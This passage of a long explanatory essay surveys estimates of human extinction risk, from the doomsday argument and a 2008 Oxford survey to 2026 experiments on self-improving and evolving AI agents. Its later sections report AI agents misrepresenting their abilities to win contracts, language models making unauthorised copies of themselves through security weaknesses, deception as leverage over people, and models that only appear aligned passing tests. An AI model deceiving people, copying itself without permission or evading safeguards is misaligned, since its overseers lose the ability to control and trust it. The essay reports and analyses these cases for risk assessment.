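Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and compare two possible futures. In one, humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion births. In the other, it lasts for 200 trillion. A random person has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the future is short, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is long. Someone who gave the short future a probability of 1 percent, and then treated their own early birth as evidence, would have to raise it to

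(0.01 × 1/2) / (0.01 × 1/2 + 0.99 × 1/2,000) ≈ 91 percent.

Leslie did not go nearly that far, partly because he thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet settled. His 30 percent chance of extinction was therefore a judgement rather than the output of a formula. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used a similar argument in 1993, with a more optimistic result. If people today are equally likely to be living at any point in human history, there is a 2.5 percent chance that they are in its last fortieth. Humanity, with 200,000 years behind it, would then have less than 200,000/39, or about 5,100, years left. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of this general kind and rated such arguments very low for rigour.

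Bostrom thought the doomsday argument did not apply to humanity's situation. In his 2002 paper, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no time limit, although he was mainly discussing the next couple of centuries. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth and asteroids tenth among the dangers, but this ranking covered only sudden extinction. Flawed superintelligence also appeared on a separate list of disasters that people might survive, so the ranking does not show AI's share of the 25 percent.

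He expected most of the risk to come from technology, because people had a long record of surviving natural dangers but no such record with their own inventions. This is a good reason to rank new technology above asteroids, but it does not show that the risk is 25 percent rather than 2 percent.

Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes fight off robot warriors, but hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out, because that would be dull. They may therefore find the first kind of disaster more believable than they should. This bias gives more reason to doubt stories of rebellious robots than to doubt scenarios in which an indifferent machine wins before anyone notices.

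In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. Beard and colleagues class this as an individual opinion given without clear reasoning. Rees was not necessarily more worried about extinction than Leslie, because civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. Leslie's figure is for extinction, and it would come to about 7 percent per century if the danger were spread evenly over his five centuries.

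### The 2008 Oxford survey

A separate figure for AI came from a conference on global catastrophic risks that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held on 17–20 July 2008. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković organised it to bring together some of the contributors to their new book on the subject (IEET, *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, 2008), and it included scholars from many disciplines (Oxford Martin School, *Conference*). For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked the participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for six of the eight dangers on the form.

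| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent.

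For AI, the estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, while for nuclear war the extinction estimate is a tenth of the estimate for a billion deaths. The respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. That fits the runaway scenario, in which a machine powerful enough to overcome human resistance would have no reason to stop partway.

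The respondents also thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. An AI that used replicators to kill people could belong in either the AI row or the weapons row. The estimate for nanotechnology weapons looks high in hindsight because no assembler is known to exist, although most of the period it covers is still ahead.

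Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The respondents were people at one small specialist event who chose to fill in an informal questionnaire, and the published results do not include a count. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than other experts do. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some of those blanks meant zero.

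Medians can also mislead because, unlike one person's probabilities, they cannot be reliably multiplied together. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of superintelligence at 90 percent and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1 percent. A second puts both at 50 percent, and a third says 1 percent and 90 percent. The median answer to each question is 50 percent, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25 percent chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.9, 25 and 0.9 percent, and the median of those is only 0.9 percent. Anyone who estimates the four steps of the runaway scenario from separate survey questions could make this mistake.

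The survey form did not list asteroids, although some respondents suggested adding them, so the results cannot show how the same people would have compared AI with an impact. Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports that speakers at the conference did calculate the chances that asteroids, comets or gamma-ray bursts could wipe out humanity.

Beard and colleagues found that every source in their review that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They recommended more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give reasons for their estimates, read one another's anonymized reasons and then revise their estimates. This can correct mistakes that a single questionnaire would miss, though the experts would still have no record of past AI disasters to work from.

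### Kent and the asteroid test

Yudkowsky made this point in his chapter on AI for the book launched at the conference. People can use actuarial statistics to assign small annual probabilities to asteroid strikes, and they can use a precise, well-confirmed model to rule out proposed disasters in physics experiments or show that they are extremely improbable. Neither method was available for AI, which Yudkowsky thought made it "more worrisome, not less". Nobody can therefore offer the kind of reassurance about AI that astronomers can offer about asteroids, although the lack of statistics is not evidence that the danger is large.

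Even physicists' reassurance about the risk from a new particle collider was less secure than it looked. Around 2000, some people worried that the collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that high-energy particles from space cause similar collisions, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. One group used this evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster during the collider's planned ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million.

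The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought this bound too weak to settle the matter. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied it by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives an expected 120 deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. He stressed that 1 in 50 million was an upper limit and that the true risk was probably zero. But an upper limit that would be unacceptable as an estimate does not by itself show that an experiment is safe.

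The physicists had also misread their own result. They wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound allowed a risk of up to 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run. Over 500 million years, or 50 million runs, that allows a high probability of destroying the Earth. A second group at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and dropped the remark after Kent criticised it.

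Some people involved in collider policy considered a simpler standard, the asteroid test, under which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural extinction risk from asteroids. Impacts like Chicxulub happen about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that people would survive one, the extinction risk is perhaps 1 in a billion per year.

Kent rejected the test, though he acknowledged that many thoughtful people found it reasonable. He asked why one high risk should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He added that an asteroid impact is a poor example of a risk people must accept, because they might be able to prevent it.

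The two risks also add up, so an AI risk equal to the asteroid risk would double the total. Comparing them helps decide which danger deserves more attention, but it cannot show that either is small enough to ignore. The survey's 5 percent for AI would fail even this lenient test, because averaged over the years to 2100 it is about 1 in 1,800 a year, more than 500,000 times the limit.

Kent preferred to compare catastrophes with risks that governments already regulate. British guidelines for radioactive waste aimed for a yearly chance below 1 in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. The same standard gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year for an accident that would kill 6 billion. If future generations count equally, and humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the limit falls to about 10^−22. Kent conceded that these limits might be too strict because they leave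 out the benefits of an experiment. Benefits would matter much more for a technology that might cure diseases than for a single physics experiment, but they could only justify taking a risk and would not make the risk negligible.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even someone who calculated a risk of 10^−15 would have good reason to doubt the figure, because people make mistakes much more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for its low probability is sound. A safety study gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

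P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a study puts a catastrophe at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^−6 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 2 × 10^−6.

The possibility of a flaw has doubled the risk. Under the same two assumptions about flaws, it affects smaller estimates much more.

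| The study's estimate | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | Just over 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

If the study's own figure is below about 1 in a million, it hardly affects the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at the Oxford conference. Unless the argument for such a figure is almost inconceivably reliable, the main uncertainty is whether the argument is correct.

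A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

Besides arithmetic errors, a calculation can be wrong because its model leaves out something important, as happened in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay heats it.

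The strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to bound. It did have a flaw, because it left out the survival bias that Tegmark and Bostrom studied, and the collider had been running for five years before they noticed. Correcting this gave an even smaller bound, below 10^−12 per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody could have known that in advance.

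A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments instead of one. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the new machine at CERN near Geneva, could not harm the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Any that lasted would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown those to be harmless. If they lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real.

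Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. But an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so doubt about the argument behind it should mostly raise it. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that doom is 99.9 percent certain should mostly lower the estimate.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to do so, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply their reasoning to their own method. Even if it has only a 10 percent chance of being right, a study's estimate of 1 in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

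The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what it is. A bad argument that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and a reader can keep the total probability of disaster tiny by setting P(X | not A) low enough. But the reader would then need a reason for the low value that does not depend on the original argument.

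### Why a tiny estimate for runaway AI is hard to defend

Suppose someone gives each of the scenario's four steps a probability of 1 in 100, given the steps before it. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100 million. But such estimates depend on forecasts about machines that nobody has built, so a 1 in 10 chance of a serious mistake seems modest. If the risk is 1 in 100 when there is such a mistake, this possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the total, which is 100,000 times the original estimate. Even if the risk in that case is only 1 in a million, the total rises to about 1 in 9 million.

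Smalley's "fat fingers" argument against assemblers shows how easily this can happen. Someone who trusted a Nobel laureate on his own subject would have put the probability of the nanotechnology step at zero because of a faulty argument.

This problem affects asteroid estimates much less because they have independent support. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that astronomers are badly wrong about impacts like Chicxulub, which they expect about once in a million centuries. The long survival of the genus *Homo* separately suggests that the probability of extinction from all natural causes combined is at most about 1 in 8,700 per century. Even if the true risk were that high whenever the astronomers were wrong, the possibility of error would add only about 1 in 9 million per century to the estimate. There is no comparable survival record for AI that would limit the effect of a faulty argument.

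The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. People who dismiss the danger therefore need to be extremely sure, while people who only want others to take it seriously do not.

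Critics call a version of this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price replied that the objection does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on subjective estimates like those in the Oxford survey, so it is only as strong as the judgement of the people who made them. It also supports only investigating the danger, which takes few resources, and not drastic measures such as the bombing Leitl proposed.

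## 2023 to 2026: what present AI systems show about each step of the scenario

Estimates of the danger from runaway AI depend on forecasts about machines that nobody has built, but by 2026 researchers could test parts of the scenario on existing ones. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn to produce text and computer code from very many examples. Companies train these models rather than evolving them in a world like Tierra, although some researchers now put them inside systems that do evolve.

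### Self-copying programs without an ancestor

Ray wrote Tierra's first organism by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. In each round the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split the result back into two. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. Two of these copied a character from one place to another, so a program could overwrite its partner or itself. The system did not score the programs or reward copying.

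Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Few of them can have been there by chance from the start, because they took over within the first 128 rounds in only 0.3 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent when the researchers planted a working replicator. Switching off random mutation made hardly any difference, so most of the replicators must have come from programs rewriting one another.

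Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single character can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none ever appeared by itself. None appeared in a variant with a 25-byte replicator either. A particular 25-byte string turns up about once in 10^60 random tries, so chance alone would not produce one.

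The runaway scenario doesn't depend on how replication begins, since a person can always write the first replicator. The difficulty after Tierra was getting programs that copy themselves to develop other abilities. Programs in this experiment could be no longer than 64 characters. In a related experiment without that limit, the replicators kept changing but stayed broadly similar.

### Language models as the source of mutations

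Random mutations ruin most programs. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that make sense, which is closer to the Lamarckian evolution that Farmer and Belin predicted. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes such a system. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve stores the scored programs, picks some of the better ones, and prompts Google's Gemini models to write altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs are fit.

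Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in roughly 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in physics and in running electricity grids.

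One AlphaEvolve result is a small case of Good's loop. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its mutations, and it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A 23 percent speed-up shortens the calculation by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 percent. If that saved 1 percent of the total, the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only that much. At 1 percent a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, each with a new saving. AlphaEvolve also needs problems whose answers a computer can check, and a person has to choose them.

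The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is named after an earlier idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets it edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

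A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from open-source software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues measured the SWE-bench scores on at most 200 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of several points, too small to explain a 30-point gain. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

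The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements, as Good's argument requires.

But the agents could change only the code around the language model. When Zhang and colleagues tested two other models, the best agent solved 33.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one, compared with 23.0 percent for the original agent, and 59.5 percent with the other, compared with 19.0 percent. The evolved code was therefore better than the original, but how much it achieved depended heavily on a model that only a company with a great deal of computing power could make. Zhang and colleagues did not let the system train its own model, but left that for future work.

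They had also fixed the procedure for choosing parents. Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of by its own score alone.

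### Whether improvement speeds up

Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a chain reaction, in which each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement. A rising benchmark score does not show that this is happening, since each point may take more effort than the last. AI companies have more direct evidence, because they use their models to develop the next ones.

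Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of this evidence in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In one benchmark, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored too high for the benchmark to measure further progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

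Claude was also writing most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share as 80 percent, while the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it above 90 percent. If the engineers were still writing as much as before, 80 percent would mean five times as much code in total, and 90 percent would mean ten times as much. If Claude was only replacing code they would have written anyway, the total would not have changed. The share of code is therefore a poor measure of the pace of research.

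The Next Web reports that human review of code had become the main constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing code used to be half of the work and now takes a tenth as long, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before (0.5 + 0.05), which is less than twice as fast. An AI company could remove the constraint, and gain the most speed, by having AI review the code too. That would also remove a safeguard, because the human reviewers are the people most likely to notice that a system is doing something nobody wanted.

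Anthropic considered three futures. In the first, progress stalls. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its measurements showed no sign of flattening, but that is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. In the second, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems develop their successors without people. Anthropic placed itself on the second path and called for a way, verifiable by every country, to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide.

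There is also evidence that AI can surpass human experts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 cooperating AI agents had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said the agents took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to check the proof by computer. If the solution is correct, AI has solved a mathematical problem that no human had solved. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would require AI to surpass human experts in nearly every field, including fields where no computer can check the answer.

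The economists Lo and Zhao have also put Farmer and Belin's prediction about speed into mathematical form. They compare three populations that must adapt to a changed environment. In the first, behaviour is fixed at birth and only natural selection changes the mix of behaviours. Members of the second learn and pass on what they learn. Members of the third also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest, as Farmer and Belin expected.

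More testing brings diminishing returns, however. In the most favourable case, generating *n* variants raises the rate of adaptation by about 2 log *n*, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. For harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. This is evidence against the idea that running more copies would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. But the model describes how quickly a population reaches a best behaviour that is fixed in advance, whereas a runaway AI would have to keep finding better behaviours.

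### What selection rewards

Leitl and Goertzel disagreed in 2000 about whether selection would make AI useful to people or ruthless. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this question with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same Claude model and differed only in their prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a prompt the model had written by varying a successful agent's prompt.

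In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token, or fragment of a word, it wrote. After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the first market and fallen from 37 to 10 percent in the second.

At the start of the second market, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per problem and so lost 209 units a round, which would bankrupt it in five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but they skipped the working needed to get hard sums right, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and no information about how the market paid them. The first market supports Goertzel, since selection for usefulness produced useful agents. The second partly supports Leitl, because a market may reward something other than usefulness,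 and whatever it fails to reward can collapse without anyone intending harm.

To see what happened without selection, the researchers also removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, the model tended to write prompts that encouraged careful work, and rewarding brevity was enough to overcome that tendency.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in theory. In their model, each generation one of two actions succeeds, and the members that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the growth lost per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

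R = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *p* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, R is about 0.19, so the lineage typically grows by about 18 percent less each generation than it could. If the agents judge their variants by a test that mistakenly treats 0.5 as ideal, testing more variants brings them to 0.5 sooner. Their scores become perfect, but the lineage still grows more slowly than it could. Natural selection can eventually correct such an error, because lineages that do badly in reality shrink, but this may take a long time. It would also correct the error only toward faster growth, which need not be what people want.

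Other experiments have produced behaviour closer to what Leitl feared. In one that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. In another, which involved no evolution, models that researchers had trained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully in other ways.

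### Domesticated or feral

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection and so give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. He and his colleague Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication, because people decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience, even in a highly competitive market. Boudry agrees that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without supervision, but he thinks this is still some way off.

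The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In ecosystem scenarios, they say, even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating and parasitism, as Tierra's did. They also think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. The example of viruses and bacteria supports this, since they have no intelligence, and Boudry himself points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. But a pest that people cannot eradicate is much less dangerous than one that causes human extinction.

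Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour. This is a serious problem when failures are rare. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of staying hidden through a test of 1,000 uses, and might then appear thousands of times a day in a popular system.

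Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that language models have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. The ability still weakens part of Boudry's case, because control over copying separates domesticated systems from feral ones.

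To evolve in the wild, the copies would also have to differ from one another, pass on their differences, and find enough computing power to keep running. The market experiment shows that changes in prompts alone can create the differences. The ingredients of feral evolution have appeared separately. The market agents could not copy themselves, and the self-copying systems did not have to compete for survival. Combining the ingredients outside a laboratory would be harder than any of these experiments, if only because the owners of the computers would try to stop it.

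Müller and colleagues want governments to act before the danger is certain and propose, among other things, controlling which systems may replicate. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that testing one version of a self-improving system is not enough, because its successors can inherit and spread a fault. The test Yudkowsky proposed in 2000 had the same weakness.

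There is less evidence for the step to physical power. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, but engineers checked the change and factories run by people make the chips. Self-copying nanofactories remain hypothetical. A system that copied itself to other computers would gain processing power, but to handle matter it would still need robots, or people whom it could pay, persuade or deceive. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, which could further expand what those systems can do.

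### Training instead of evolution

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained models. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, first at predicting text and then at giving answers or completing tasks. Leitl expected evolved AI to be ruthless because its ancestors would have survived by competing. A language model has no such ancestors, which weakens the old fear in one respect. Its makers decide whether to copy it, and they can discard versions that behave badly. It has also learned much about what people value from their writing, although it won't necessarily act on that knowledge.

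Training makes the fear stronger in other respects. Developers reward behaviour they can observe rather than writing a model's aims line by line, so a model that shares their aims and one that only acts as if it did may pass the same tests. Vinge said in 1998 that he would expect the Singularity if programmers began to use unpredictable, biological methods for very complex systems, and training fits that description fairly well. Trained models also provide a source of variations that often work, which Tierra lacked. An AI made vicious by a struggle for survival therefore looks less likely than it did to Leitl, but a powerful system with aims that nobody chose looks more likely.

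### The extropians' debate of January 2026

Yudkowsky now holds an extreme form of the second view. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its conclusion. On 9 January 2026 he debated the subject online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had all been influential on the Extropians mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate from an openly pro-AI position.

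Yudkowsky argued that nobody can inspect the inner workings of language models, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would inevitably kill everyone. He once hoped to design a Friendly AI but now considers that project a failure, because developers do not understand the systems they are making.

More stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI. Everyone alive is dying of old age, he said, and AI could help to prevent it. The strength of this argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI would end all deaths at once, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would mean about 600 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. Yudkowsky, who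 thinks extinction nearly certain, would accept a far longer delay, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would reject even ten years. If future generations count as well, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

Vita-More pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." People and machines may therefore not need to agree perfectly. But the comparison is reassuring only if neither side can overpower the other, since people with different aims live together partly because none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest.

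Mindplex says little about Sandberg's position, except that he and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented the paperclip maximizer, a machine similar to Bostrom's bench-maker that turns everything into paperclips. It credits several other arguments only to "other participants". One was that language models are merely tools for building a more transparent "white box" AI that would reason like a scientist. People would then have to trust the opaque language models to build it correctly, or be able to check it themselves. Another argument, which Yudkowsky doubted, was that people might enhance their own brains and develop alongside the machines.

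The participants also disagreed about force. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and said he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if there were a conventional war. In 2000 he had condemned Leitl's threat to bomb AI researchers as murder. A treaty between governments answers only part of his old objection. It would not leave frightened individuals to decide whom to attack, but governments can also be wrong about which research would end the world.

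The others preferred a "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If each of five safeguards stops nine dangerous events out of ten, and they fail independently, only one event in 100,000 gets past them all. That is an excellent defence against an ordinary accident, but Yudkowsky demands far more. The two sides could not agree because the calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. A machine clever enough to get around one safeguard could probably get around the next, and people would have no chance to repair the safeguards afterwards.

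## AI and asteroid risk on one scale: estimates from 2020 to 2026

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tabulated his own estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with human values) and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet impact. His other estimates included 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers combined.

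On these figures, AI is 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact to cause an existential catastrophe this century (0.1/0.000001). Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If both are off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as about 11,000 or as high as 900,000.

Michael Aird, who studied existential risk at Convergence Analysis, thought a factor of three was surprisingly precise for this subject. A commenter on his 2020 post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which can put a figure off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. A factor of three is reasonable for asteroids, since Ord's figure matches the average frequency of Chicxulub-scale impacts. There is no similar check on the AI figure. The true risk from AI can be at most ten times Ord's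 estimate, which would make it 100 percent, but it could be thousands of times lower.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord described changes since his book that lower the risk from AI and others that raise it. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to defeat any opponent and had no information about human values. Language models already contain a great deal of information about those values, so he thought the remaining challenge was to make the models act on them. Language models were also not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them. The risk had risen because the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety.

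### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others. The institute could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so on the long-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

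The table gives median answers for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
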